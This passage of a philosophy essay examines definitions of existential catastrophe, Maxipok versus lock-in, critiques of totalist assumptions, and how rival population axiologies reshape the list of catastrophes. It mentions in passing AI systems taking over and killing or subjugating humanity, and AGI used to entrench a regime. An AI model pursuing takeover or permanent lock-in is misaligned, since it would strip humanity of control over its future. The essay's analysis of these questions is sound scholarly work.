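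A defender of Dichotomy can question how likely such a mixed future is. *Beyond Maxipok* gives this kind of future a low probability because the groups could trade with each other. If thousands of groups shared space, their successes and failures might also average out to about the same total whatever we did now. Survival would then be the main thing to secure. The division of resources counts most strongly against Dichotomy if there are only a few groups and we can affect their shares.

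MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that nobody should be confident about whether the future is all-or-nothing or varies by degrees. If we give some credence to each possibility, our overall expectations vary by degrees too. In Strong World Government, a supporter of Maxipok would need to be confident that civilisation would recover completely from the government's harmful effects. If the probability of complete recovery is *q*, the expected gain is 1 − 5(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* is above 80%.

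That calculation assumes that the future matters equally whether or not civilisation converges. If a good future were worth ten times as much when civilisation converges, forming the government would be better whenever *q* was above about 29%. One might think the stakes are higher in those cases because people will converge only if there are moral truths to discover, and perhaps nothing matters so much if there are none. MacAskill and Assadi answer that moral truths wouldn't guarantee convergence. The dictator who refuses to hear moral arguments could exist in a world with moral truths, and the stakes there would be just as high.

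### Whether smaller changes last

Good futures may differ greatly in value, but Maxipok could still be right if nothing short of an existential catastrophe makes a lasting difference. Very few decisions made in ancient Egypt seem to matter now, and ours may matter as little in five thousand years. The strongest form of this view, which MacAskill and Assadi call persistence scepticism, holds that the effects of everything except the extinction of human-originating civilisation eventually fade, even those of world wars and global dictatorships.

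But persistence scepticism would not support Maxipok. If the effects of even a global dictatorship fade in the long run, there is no long-term reason to prevent Dictatorship, which Maxipok tells us to avoid. The view instead supports a narrower rule, which MacAskill and Assadi call Max-PS, of maximising the probability that human-originating civilisation survives. Under this rule, an AI takeover that killed every human would not count as a failure, because the AI systems would carry on a civilisation that humans had started. Max-PS would therefore give no reason to work on making AI share human aims, which Ord ranks as the highest priority in *The Precipice*.

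MacAskill and Assadi also think persistence scepticism is probably false, because of lock-in, where civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They describe two ways this could happen. One depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. A government could have an AGI system enforce a constitution. Unlike human officials, the system could make exact copies of itself, store backups in many places, and check itself against the originals to make sure its goals hadn't changed.

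The other way is through the settlement of space. Star systems are so far apart that a group holding one might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker. The first group to arrive could then hold the system indefinitely and preserve its values and form of government there. Earlier events could affect either kind of lock-in. For example, a dictator who seizes power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then acquire AGI and make the regime permanent.

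MacAskill and Assadi judge that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen was less sure in an online discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. He argued that extinction is permanent but values and institutions usually change, so the effects of efforts to improve them seem much more likely to fade unless a lock-in comes soon. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century was "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much and that the answer depended on what lock-in means.

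These are rough personal judgements, and comparing the two probabilities would not settle the matter anyway, because how much we can change an outcome matters as much as how likely it is. Suppose there is a 2% chance of extinction and a project could reduce it by a tenth, to 1.8%. If extinction scores 0 and survival scores 100, the project adds 0.2 points in expectation. Another project that could make a locked-in future 20 points better would add the same amount if the chance of lock-in were only 1%.

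*Beyond Maxipok* treats lasting effects as exceptions too. We can foresee almost nothing beyond a "foresight horizon", perhaps a thousand years away or much less, except states stable enough to last. Extinction is one, which explains the appeal of Maxipok. Another is good reflective governance, in which the people or systems in charge are wise enough to keep improving how they make decisions. The essay therefore makes reaching that state a second aim, but advises against committing to a particular version yet, since we don't know what good reflection requires and might leave out something essential.

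### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

In an online discussion of MacAskill and Assadi's argument, one critic objected that Maxipok is only a rule of thumb and so can't be false. "Never lend money to friends" may be good advice even though it is sometimes wrong. The critic argued that people need a better rule before they give up such a rule, and that a case like Strong World Government shows only that Maxipok has exceptions. The critic also thought Maxipok could rest on a weaker assumption than Dichotomy. Perhaps most of the lock-ins that would keep us from the best futures would also eliminate more than nine-tenths of the value. They would then be existential catastrophes, and Maxipok would already imply that we should prevent them.

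This is a good defence of giving Maxipok some weight, but it doesn't show how often exceptions occur. The critic accepted that a division of space between better and worse groups would be an exception. Maxipok doesn't account for decisions of that kind, so it will be a poor guide if they are among the most important we face.

Another practical advantage of Maxipok is that people with different ideals can agree on it, as Ord claims of existential security. A plan to improve the world's values raises the question of whose values to promote. In the discussion Tremlett hosted, the researcher Tyler John described trajectory changes as "longterm power grabs" by people with particular values, though he called this view cynical and oversimplified.

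In reply to a similar point, MacAskill argued that the popularity of preventing extinction is also a reason to work on something else. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million. By that standard, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed all of them. Hardly anyone would pay to improve the use of resources outside the solar system, so an extra researcher working on that might achieve more. Others in the discussion, including Tremlett, doubted the estimate because officials designed the $10 million figure for much smaller trade-offs. MacAskill didn't expect governments to spend such sums, and his point that other work is more neglected doesn't depend on the exact amount.

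Instead of Maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi propose that we avoid bad lock-ins and improve any that do occur. Governments could write treaties that lapse unless later generations renew them, or temporarily ban claims to resources in space. They could also make sure that no single country or company controls AGI. MacAskill and Assadi call the most important subjects "grand challenges", meaning events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. Strong World Government qualifies because the choice about it changes the expected value by about 4%.

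This is still a threshold, but it applies to how much difference our decisions make rather than to how bad an event would be. An asteroid that would kill everyone but has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth threatens an existential catastrophe. It isn't a grand challenge, because even a perfect defence would raise the expected value by only about a millionth. The 0.1% threshold is as arbitrary as a loss threshold of 50% or 90%, and a cheap project that raises the expected value by 0.05% may be a better use of money than an expensive one that raises it by 0.2%. The threshold is therefore more useful for deciding which problems to investigate first than for choosing between projects.

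## Whether "humanity's potential" presupposes total utilitarianism

Every definition covered so far, except the purely descriptive ones, depends on an axiology. Defenders say that readers can supply their own. Some critics answer that the field's founders assumed total utilitarianism and that the standard definitions still depend on it.

Cremer and Kemp call the founders' outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism. Transhumanism is the view that it would be valuable for us to become, or give way to, beings with longer and richer lives than ours. Strong longtermism is the view that, in at least some situations, we ought to do whatever we expect to be best for the very long run. Together these views suggest that a future with the most advanced technology could contain vast amounts of wellbeing, that failing to reach it would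 be an existential catastrophe, and that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent this. Cremer and Kemp treat the approach as an ideal type, as people do when they speak of capitalism although capitalist countries differ, and don't claim that everyone in the field believes all of it.

Torres, a former longtermist, makes the charge more fiercely. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), a Current Affairs essay, says that fulfilling "our potential" means subjugating nature, maximising economic productivity, replacing humanity with a posthuman species, colonising the universe, and filling computer simulations with an enormous number of happy beings. On this account, an existential risk is anything that would prevent this. In *Against longtermism*, Torres adds that putting this "supposed potential" above everything else makes harm to actual people more likely.

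The history partly supports them. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, describe three overlapping waves of research. The first was explicitly transhumanist. The second was longtermist and followed the growth of effective altruism after 2009, while the third has paid more attention to global systems and less to ethics. In an interview with Mindplex, Torres said that existential risk originally meant anything that might stop us from creating a posthuman civilisation. Bostrom's 2002 definition was broader, covering any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". But his paper classified the risks partly by whether humanity would become posthuman, so Torres is right that transhumanism shaped the early work.

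However, the charge combines two claims. One is that "humanity's potential" makes no sense unless totalism is true. The other is that the people who use the phrase usually have something like totalism in mind, even if it makes sense on many views of value. The history is evidence for the second claim, but little evidence for or against the first.

### Technological maturity and the verdict on Plateau

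Bostrom's 2013 typology is the best evidence that the definition itself depends on particular values. All four of its classes refer to technological maturity, which is defined in terms of economic productivity and control over nature. One class is permanent stagnation short of maturity, so Plateau counts as an existential catastrophe regardless of how its people live.

Torres gave a fuller version of Plateau in a 2020 paper, discussed in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Is existential risk a useless category?* In it, technology advances for ten more years. Medicine cures Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and heart disease, life expectancy rises to 95, and the population settles at about 8 billion. Then progress stops for good, and people live in these conditions for a billion years, until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.

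About 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> people would live in Plateau. Bostrom estimated that a civilisation that spread through space could simulate 10<sup>58</sup> happy lives. A totalist who thinks that this future is achievable, and that its lives would be as good as ours, must conclude that Plateau realises less than one part in 10<sup>41</sup> of the possible value. Compared with that total, Plateau is hardly better than Extinction. One reader in the thread reasonably objected that a difference can be negligible compared with utopia without being negligible in absolute terms.

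Another reader agreed with Torres that Plateau is no catastrophe, unless humanity can never leave the Earth, which would make its eventual extinction inevitable. But in Torres's case technology has stalled for good, so people probably can't leave, and by this reader's own condition Plateau should count as a catastrophe. It would be one because humanity's history ends sooner than it had to, regardless of how many people there are.

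Bostrom's reason for wanting technology doesn't depend on totalism either, since it is part of his case for keeping our options open. Someone who suspects that the best life is quiet and contemplative might still want a civilisation that could deflect an asteroid or change its mind. This is a good argument for technological maturity as a means, but it doesn't show that people who have thought carefully and decided against more technology have failed. In counting them as failures, the typology goes further than the phrase "desirable future development" requires.

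Ord's definition is more accommodating, at least as Haydn Belfield reads it in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021). Belfield says that if humanity decided after the Long Reflection to stay human and never leave the Earth, longtermists would not necessarily think it had destroyed its potential, since it would have chosen how to use that potential. A Plateau that people choose in this way could therefore be a success.

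### Five objections to the neutral wording

Cremer and Kemp accept that the definitions by Ord and by Cotton-Barratt and Ord are neutral in theory, but give five reasons to think they are not neutral in practice.

The examples used to illustrate "humanity's potential" can be less neutral than the term itself. The last chapter of *The Precipice* admiringly describes transhumanist expansion into space. Cremer and Kemp also complain that Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and that no one explains why farming brings us closer to our potential. The best reply is that foragers can't deflect asteroids or move to another planet, so they would probably have less time for whatever humanity turns out to value. But our species has already lasted about 300,000 years, most of them without farming. Someone who would be satisfied with a few hundred thousand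 more years of free and equal life has no reason to call a return to foraging a catastrophe. The example depends on the view that more time is better, which is weaker than totalism but isn't neutral.

Ord's plan puts existential security before the Long Reflection, and Cremer and Kemp ask how anyone could confirm that our potential is safe without knowing what it consists of. They suggest a partial answer, which is that almost nobody would want to live in a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike would eliminate many plausibly good futures. We can guard against threats that would destroy everything without knowing which futures are valuable, so for those threats the plan isn't circular. But a permanent ban on human enhancement would close off some futures, and widespread enhancement might close off others. Nobody can say which of the two threatens our potential without first deciding what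 is worth keeping.

Some of these choices can't wait for a Long Reflection. Even Covid, a much smaller crisis, set people with different ideas of a good society against each other. Cremer and Kemp's main example is AI, which Ord considers the largest source of existential risk. He recommends research into making highly capable AI safe, while they would also consider delaying AI development, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. They suspect his advice reflects either a belief that nobody can stop technology or a wish to have the technology.

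Belfield answers a similar complaint from Torres by saying that longtermists more commonly propose speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. Belfield admits that this assumes technological development as a whole is hard to stop, and that one may reasonably question the assumption. If Ord's advice depends on the same assumption, it depends on a forecast, and even a wrong forecast need not be a disguised preference for utopia. Cremer and Kemp's general point still holds, though. Favouring reversible measures lets us put off many decisions, but some measures will permanently deprive somebody of something they value.

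Cremer and Kemp also think that hidden values are worse than stated ones, since Bostrom's open transhumanism at least lets readers see what they might want to reject. Their complaint about hidden values is a fair criticism of many forecasts but a weak one of the definition, which leaves the values for its user to specify. Anyone who publishes a probability of existential catastrophe has had to choose some values, and should say which futures they counted as ruined, and why.

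Using expected value removes much of the vagueness behind the remaining objection, which is that the definitions are too vague for anyone to replicate a risk assessment. We don't need a separate rule about how likely a loss must be to last, because a tyranny with a 30% chance of ending removes less expected value than one with a 1% chance. We also don't need a minimum probability for extinction to count as an existential risk, because a one-in-a-billion chance is still a risk, though a very small one. Two teams with different ethics could also agree on a value for humanity's future for the purposes of a calculation, much as accountants agree on a discount rate, and then check each other's work, though their answer would be useful only to people who accepted that value.

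### What the origins of an idea prove

The published replies to Torres mostly argue that people can use a concept without accepting everything its inventors believed. Belfield concedes that many of the criticisms of Bostrom are right, but thinks later authors have reformulated the case for protecting the future so that it doesn't need his more unusual commitments. *Remarks about longtermism*, by an employee of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford, argues that Torres treats one kind of technological utopianism as the whole of longtermism. It admits that some early proponents arguably put too much emphasis on utopia. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* similarly objects to Torres bundling several ideologies together as TESCREAL, pointing out that an effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without being a transhumanist.

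They are right that using a concept doesn't logically commit someone to the values of the person who developed it. Francis Galton, who developed the statistical idea of correlation, also campaigned for eugenics, but calculating a correlation doesn't make a doctor a eugenicist. Still, Galton's interests influenced what he chose to measure, and anyone who adopted his research questions along with his method would have inherited some of his values. The same could happen to people who adopt Bostrom's list of catastrophes along with his definition.

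People can also easily confuse which events a definition covers with how much priority those events deserve. The Current Affairs essay treats the priorities that Bostrom set out for total utilitarians as a demand on everyone. Someone who isn't a total utilitarian may agree that extinction would be an existential catastrophe and still think that relieving poverty deserves equal priority.

This weakens one of Cremer and Kemp's arguments. They say that Ord's appeals to civilisational virtue and to obligations between generations give people with different moral theories a reason to care about extinction, but no reason to accept strong longtermism. They may well be right, but a person can use Ord's definition without being a strong longtermist.

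*The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in Radical Philosophy, argues that longtermists insist on respecting moral uncertainty but still lean towards utilitarianism, and in particular that they reject the "intuition of neutrality", the idea that it matters how well people live but not how many people there are. This describes many longtermists reasonably well, but someone who shares the intuition can still speak of humanity's potential, meaning how well future people could live. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres tells readers not to care about existential risks "in the canonical sense" because a utopian vision is central to that sense, which leaves open whether they should care about existential risks defined without that vision.

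### Replacing totalism with another view of value

We can test Cotton-Barratt and Ord's claim that "value" is only a placeholder by filling it in with a view other than totalism. Suppose someone thinks what matters is that humanity lives in free and fair societies. On her view, every century in which it does adds the same amount of value, regardless of population or technology.

Bostrom's one-sentence definition still works for someone who takes "desirable future development" to mean a long run of free and fair centuries, which extinction or a permanent tyranny would prevent. Ord's definition works in the same way. To use expected value, she estimates how many such centuries to expect and asks whether an event would remove most of them. The only part she can't adopt is Bostrom's typology, because using it would mean judging civilisations by their productivity and control over nature.

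Greaves's extinction benchmark assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad. This assumption is separate from totalism, and some people who reason as totalists reject it. Greaves cites the argument that humans harm other animals so much that our early extinction would be an improvement by total utilitarian standards. Other philosophers have argued that extinction might be terrible for reasons unrelated to the sum of wellbeing. For people whose doubts come from the harm to animals, Greaves suggests a benchmark based only on the intrinsic value of human lives. She also expects people who don't think extinction is very bad to still want a concept of existential catastrophe, since many of them would apply it to a totalitarian takeover.

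The expected-value formula also requires value to be quantifiable, because losing 90% of it makes no sense if outcomes can only be ranked as better or worse. Some ethical views can't meet this condition, but many besides totalism can. If anything, the formula is too permissive, since someone who believed that a final world war would bring about the kingdom of God would have to classify the war as an existential eucatastrophe.

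The list of catastrophes that count as existential depends more on the choice of values than the formula does. The table compares totalism with the view just described and with a more modest view, on which no one should ask more of the future than a free and fair life for as long as the Earth stays habitable. The comparison assumes a high loss threshold and fairly good prospects before the catastrophe.

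| Outcome | Total wellbeing | Every free and fair century counts | A free and fair life on Earth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Dictatorship | Catastrophe if its subjects live badly | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| A permanent fall of 95% in population, with life otherwise as good | Catastrophe | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
| A permanent return to foraging | Catastrophe | Catastrophe if humanity could otherwise have lasted far longer | Depends on how foragers live and how long they last |
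| Plateau | Catastrophe if a much larger future was likely enough | Catastrophe if a much longer future was likely enough | Not a catastrophe |

The person who counts centuries doesn't care about population, but she may still have to agree with Bostrom about Plateau. On Beckstead's cautious figures, humanity's expected lifespan is at least 10 billion years. If all that time would be free and fair, settling for a guaranteed billion years means losing at least nine-tenths of the expected value. Bostrom's verdict follows from the idea that each additional unit of a good thing adds the same amount of value. Totalism applies that idea to wellbeing, but people can also apply it to justice or knowledge. Cremer and Kemp are therefore wrong to blame the verdict on total utilitarianism alone.

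Dictatorship fits totalism less well than the other two views. If a tyrant settled the galaxy and kept an enormous population moderately happy, a totalist might have to prefer that to a smaller, free civilisation. Greaves avoids this problem by specifying that most people under the regime live badly. But totalists share Ord's worry about a world that never recognises some key injustice only to the extent that the injustice makes lives worse. His list of catastrophes therefore differs from the one a totalist would write.

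### How far the usual lists depend on these values

The substitutions count strongly against the claim that the formula presupposes totalism, but the claim about how it is applied is partly true. Bostrom's typology treats a particular kind of progress as the standard of success. Greaves takes care to leave room for other values, but still describes the cases short of extinction as generally involving a massive reduction in total welfare. If the permanently harsher climate in her example left fewer people, each living as well as before, only someone who thinks the number of people matters would count it as a great loss.

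There is less evidence about the field as a whole. Cremer and Kemp rely mainly on its best-known works, and they note that Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had been cited a combined 1,046 times. Those citations are evidence of influence, but people also cite papers they disagree with. A stronger test would be to recalculate published risk estimates using different moral values and see how much the estimates changed.

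Ord's estimates suggest that the effect might vary by risk. According to the Current Affairs essay, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent machines at one in ten, more than half of his total of one in six. If most of that is the chance that machines kill or permanently subjugate everyone, replacing totalism with either of the other views in the table would barely change his estimate. He puts the risk from climate change at one in 1,000, because he thinks its typical effects "would not destroy our potential".

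Torres objects that these effects include the loss of the Maldives and the possible displacement of 18 million people in Bangladesh by 2050. But rejecting totalism is not enough to make these count as existential catastrophes. All three views in the table are ways of judging the future of humanity as a whole, and someone who held any of them could agree with Ord if civilisation eventually recovered. Someone who accepts Ord's forecast but disagrees with him about these cases would have to think that the permanent loss of a people's homeland can be an existential catastrophe however well the rest of humanity does.

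## How rival theories of population ethics change the list of catastrophes

Anyone who rejects totalism still needs some way to compare futures that contain different numbers of people. Population axiology is the part of ethics that studies these comparisons. Greaves's *Population axiology* (2017) surveys the main theories and finds a serious objection to each. Further searching may not help, because several philosophers have proved that certain sets of very plausible conditions are inconsistent, so every theory must violate at least one condition in each set. People therefore have to decide which implausible result they mind least, and their choice affects which events they should call existential catastrophes.

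In an invented example, ten people are alive, each with a lifetime welfare of 50, where 0 is the point at which a life becomes worth living. Humanity is on course for a good future, in which another 1,000 people will live at a level of 80. In Extinction, the ten would die painlessly but early, cutting their lifetime welfare to 30, and nobody else would be born. In Plateau, only 100 more people would live, at a level of 60. In Dictatorship, assuming no escape is possible, 1,000 more people would live at a level of 1. The ten keep their welfare of 50 in every future except Extinction.

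To apply the extinction benchmark, we divide the value an event removes from the good future by the value Extinction would remove. A loss above 100% means the event is worse than Extinction.

### Adding welfare up or averaging it

The total view adds up everyone's welfare. It is appealing because a good life seems to be a good thing, so more good lives should be better. The good future is worth 10 × 50 + 1,000 × 80 = 80,500 and Extinction is worth 10 × 30 = 300, so the benchmark is the difference, 80,200. Plateau is worth 6,500, so it loses 74,000 compared with the good future, or about 92% of the benchmark. Dictatorship is worth 1,500 and loses about 98.5%.

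The main difficulty for the total view is what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The total view implies that, however well off a population is, some much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living would be better. In the example, a Dictatorship with 80,000 subjects would be as good as the good future. With 40,000 subjects it would lose just under half of the benchmark, so it would not count as a catastrophe at a 50% threshold. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion anyway, and Greaves notes that doing so avoids all the impossibility proofs.

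The average view ranks outcomes by average welfare, so a vast population of barely tolerable lives can never rank above a smaller one of excellent lives. The good future averages 79.7, Plateau 59.1 and Extinction 30. Plateau therefore loses 20.6 of the 49.7 points between the good future and Extinction, or about 41%, and isn't a catastrophe even at a 50% threshold. Dictatorship averages 1.5 and loses about 157%.

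But the average view sometimes implies that adding miserable people is better than adding happy ones, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose we could add to the good future either ten people at 60 or one person in torment at −50. The ten would lower the average slightly more, so on the average view we should add the tormented person. Compromise theories that behave like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones generally have the same problem. The known exception favours taking welfare from the worse off to give to the better off.

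The average view's mild rating of Plateau also depends on lives that Plateau doesn't affect, because the average covers everyone who ever lives, including people and animals who died long ago and any distant aliens. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that as this background population grows, the average view comes to agree with a theory that adds up how far each life is above or below the background average. If we add a million past beings with a welfare of 10 to the example, Plateau's loss rises from 41% to about 93%.

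The extinction benchmark was meant to cancel out whatever would happen without us, but it does so only for theories that add up value across lives. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population. If so, supporters of the average view may have to take existential catastrophes much more seriously than they expected.

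### Setting a higher bar

Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding. A life improves the world only if its welfare is above that level, so a huge population of lives barely worth living makes the world worse. With a critical level of 10, each subject of the Dictatorship lowers the total by 9 points, and the loss is about 113%. Plateau's loss is about 93%, the same as on the average view with a million past beings at 10.

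The critical level is hard to set. A low level brings back a version of the Repugnant Conclusion for lives slightly above it, while a high level implies that adding lives that seem good makes the world worse. At a critical level of 70, Plateau would be worse than Extinction, even though everyone born in it would be better off than anyone now alive.

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) adds that most animals would probably fall below a critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, so the world would be better without nearly all of them. He also considers Hanson's prediction of an economy run by copies of human minds, where copies that exist for only minutes or hours do most of the work. A totalist might think this future was excellent, but on a critical-level view it looks like a moral catastrophe.

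### People who may never exist

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Person-affecting views are meant to capture this idea, which many people find obvious when they consider whether anyone has a duty to have children.

The simplest version counts only people who are alive now. The ten are equally well off in the good future, Plateau and Dictatorship, so only Extinction counts as a loss, of 200 points. But the same reasoning would make the good future no better than a Dictatorship whose later subjects lived in agony, and Greaves calls this kind of result obviously absurd. This version also makes the benchmark very small. An ordinary disaster that cut the welfare of the ten to 38 and harmed nobody later would remove 60% of the benchmark, and only a requirement that the loss be permanent could stop the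 disaster from counting as an existential catastrophe.

Another version counts only the people who will exist whatever we do. Suppose the same 1,000 people would be born in the good future and under Dictatorship. If we compare only those two futures, the view counts all 79,000 points that these people would lose under Dictatorship. But if we also consider Extinction, as the benchmark requires, there is an outcome in which they never exist, so their welfare stops counting and the view counts no loss from Dictatorship. It is hard to believe that adding Extinction to the comparison makes Dictatorship harmless.

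A subtler version says that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, while adding a miserable one makes it worse. Critics have argued that this asymmetry favours extinction, because some future people will be miserable and the happy ones add no value. Mogensen replies with an argument from the philosopher John Broome. Suppose that Ann exists alone with a welfare of 5. Adding Ben at 1 does not make the world worse. A world where both have 4 is better than that one, because welfare is more equal and the total is higher. So the world where both have 4 can't be worse than the one where Ann is alone, even though Ann has lost a point and Ben's existence is supposed to be neutral.

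Even if adding happy people is neutral, the addition can absorb a harm that comes with it. Happy future people might therefore absorb the badness of the miserable lives, so the asymmetry between happy and miserable lives does not show that extinction would be better. But Mogensen points out that neutral additions can absorb benefits too, which makes it hard to show that survival would be better either. Many outcomes are then neither better nor worse than one another, nor exactly equal. This view may therefore not provide the definite number that the benchmark needs for the difference in value between survival and extinction.

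### Giving priority to suffering

Negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, a literal reading of Karl Popper's remark that pleasure cannot outweigh pain. It is attractive because someone in agony seems to have a claim on our help, while a pleasure that nobody ever feels does not. In 1958 R. N. Smart objected that a negative utilitarian should welcome a weapon that killed everyone instantly and painlessly. Mogensen points out that animals would go on suffering after humans were gone, so the theory clearly favours only the end of all beings that can suffer. He adds that few philosophers today accept the strict theory, though many give suffering some extra weight.

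To apply these views, we need to know how much suffering each life contains. Suppose the ten people each suffer 10 units in a full life and 6 in a life cut short. Later people each suffer 5 units in the good future or Plateau, and 40 under Dictatorship. The welfare levels given earlier already include this suffering. If we count suffering double, Plateau's loss stays at about 92%, while Dictatorship's rises to about 152%. If we count only suffering, the good future is worth −5,100 and Extinction −60, so Extinction counts as an improvement.

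| Theory | Value of good future | Value of Extinction | Loss from Plateau | Loss from Dictatorship | Catastrophes at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 80,500 | 300 | 92% | 98.5% | Extinction, Plateau, Dictatorship |
| Average, no background population | 79.7 | 30 | 41% | 157% | Extinction, Dictatorship |
| Critical level of 10 | 70,400 | 200 | 93% | 113% | Extinction, Plateau, Dictatorship |
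| Only present people count | 500 | 300 | 0% | 0% | Extinction |
| Suffering counts double | 75,400 | 240 | 92% | 152% | Extinction, Plateau, Dictatorship |
| Only suffering counts | −5,100 | −60 | No meaningful figure | No meaningful figure | The formula fails |

Plateau can stay on the list even if we reject totalism, since three of the six rows include it. On four of the six theories, including the one that counts only suffering, Dictatorship is worse than Extinction. Anyone who holds one of these four has a reason to put more effort into preventing tyranny than a totalist would. These results depend on the invented numbers. If Plateau contained 600 people instead of 100, it would lose only about 55% on the total view and would not be a catastrophe at a 90% threshold.

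### When the benchmark turns negative

Under Greaves's formula, an event is an existential catastrophe if its loss is greater than the loss threshold multiplied by the benchmark. If only suffering counts, the benchmark is −5,100 − (−60) = −5,040, and multiplying it by a loss threshold of one half gives −2,520. An event that changes nothing has a loss of 0, which is greater than −2,520, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Dictatorship also counts, with a loss of 35,000. Extinction doesn't, because its loss is −5,040, which is below −2,520.

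Dividing by the benchmark to get a percentage, as in the table, gives different wrong answers. Extinction becomes a loss of 100%, although it is an improvement under the theory, and Dictatorship becomes a loss of about −694%, which is below any threshold.

The formula becomes unreliable even before the benchmark turns negative. At a critical level of 80, the benchmark is only 200 points. An event that lowered the welfare of the 1,000 later people from 80 to 79.8 would also lose 200 points, so it would count as just as bad as Extinction.

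The benchmark is also negative for some totalists who think humans do too much harm to animals. Todd May argued in 2018 that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable, because people inflict so much torment on animals and will probably continue to. Suppose that feeding the 1,000 people of the good future requires 100,000 farm animals, each with a welfare of −1. The total falls from 80,500 to −19,500, so Extinction, worth 300, becomes the better outcome.

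This conclusion depends heavily on how bad the animals' lives are. If each had a welfare of −0.5, the good future would be worth 30,500 and the benchmark would be positive again. Experts disagree about such figures even for the most common farm animals. Mogensen reports that American farms raised nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007, and that many people think these birds' lives are not worth living, though the agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk disagree. The sum also depends on wild animals, whose numbers human activity has greatly reduced. That reduction is a loss if their lives are worth living and a gain if they are not.

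Even a totalist who ignores animals can end up with a negative benchmark by being very cautious. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) considers alternatives to expected value that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. In his model, a long happy future is worth 10<sup>19</sup> units and a long miserable future is worth −10<sup>19</sup>. The happy future has a probability of one in 100,000 and the miserable future one in 10 million, so expected value clearly favours survival.

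One way to be more cautious is to square the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. The weight of the happy future then falls to one in 10 billion, while the weight of the miserable one roughly doubles, to one in 5 million. The miserable future now has about 2,000 times the weight of the happy one, and extinction looks better than survival even when we include the mediocre futures in between. Pettigrew doesn't say whether we should accept such a result or reject one of the assumptions behind it. Mogensen argues that the case for requiring this much caution on behalf of future people fails.

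### Finding another benchmark

People who don't think extinction would be very bad need a different benchmark. Greaves thinks the right one probably depends on their reasons. She suggests only one, the intrinsic value of human lives, for people who are worried about animals. They could use it to set the scale and still count animals when they judge how bad an event is.

This works well in the farming example. The human part of the benchmark is 80,200, so at a 50% threshold an event must lose more than 40,100 points to qualify. An event that changes nothing does not qualify, and neither does Extinction, which is an improvement. If Dictatorship kept the same farms as the good future, it would qualify with a loss of 79,000 points. So would an expansion of farming from 100,000 animals to 150,000, which would lose 50,000 points. The usual lists of existential catastrophes omit such an expansion,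 but someone who holds this view should want it included.

Greaves's suggestion doesn't help someone who counts only suffering, because on that view human lives have no positive value to set the scale. Such a person could drop the minus sign and use 5,040 as the benchmark. Dictatorship would then qualify as a catastrophe, while Extinction and the uneventful afternoon would not. But this doesn't solve the problem in cases like the critical level of 80, where survival and extinction are almost equally good and tiny harms look enormous.

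It might be better to measure other events against a disaster that the person already fears. If Dictatorship defines a 100% loss, an event must add more than 17,500 units of suffering to qualify at a 50% threshold. Dictatorship is then a catastrophe by definition, but this fits Greaves's expectation that people who don't fear extinction would still apply the term to a totalitarian takeover. The drawback is that people who use this benchmark will mean something different by "50%" than people who use extinction.

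### Whether averaging over the theories helps

Few people are certain of any of these theories, so we might hope to get a single list by averaging over them. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017), Greaves and Ord examine the idea of treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. This means multiplying the value each theory assigns to an outcome by our confidence in that theory, and adding up the results.

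Averaging the theories can sometimes fix the formula by making the benchmark positive. Someone torn equally between the total view and the view that only suffering counts, using the same units for both, in effect gives suffering twice the weight of happiness, and the benchmark for that weighting is positive in the table. Someone torn equally between the total view and a critical level of 90 will choose as if the critical level were 45, which raises the benchmark from −9,800 to 35,200.

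In these cases the theories share a natural unit, but often they don't. Greaves and Ord compare four people at a welfare of 50 with sixteen people at 25. The smaller population is better by 25 points on the average view, and the larger is better by 200 on the total view. Someone equally confident in both views seems to have reason to choose the larger. But multiplying all the average view's values by a million wouldn't change how it ranks outcomes, and the smaller population would then have a much higher expected value. Neither theory specifies how many points of total welfare equal one point of average welfare.

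Whether Plateau counts as a catastrophe depends on this exchange rate. For someone equally confident in the total and average views, Plateau loses about 92% if one point of average welfare counts the same as one point of total welfare. At a rate of a million to one, it loses about 42%. With a 50% threshold, Plateau stops being a catastrophe at about 8,000 to one, and there is no obvious reason to prefer rates on one side of that point to rates on the other.

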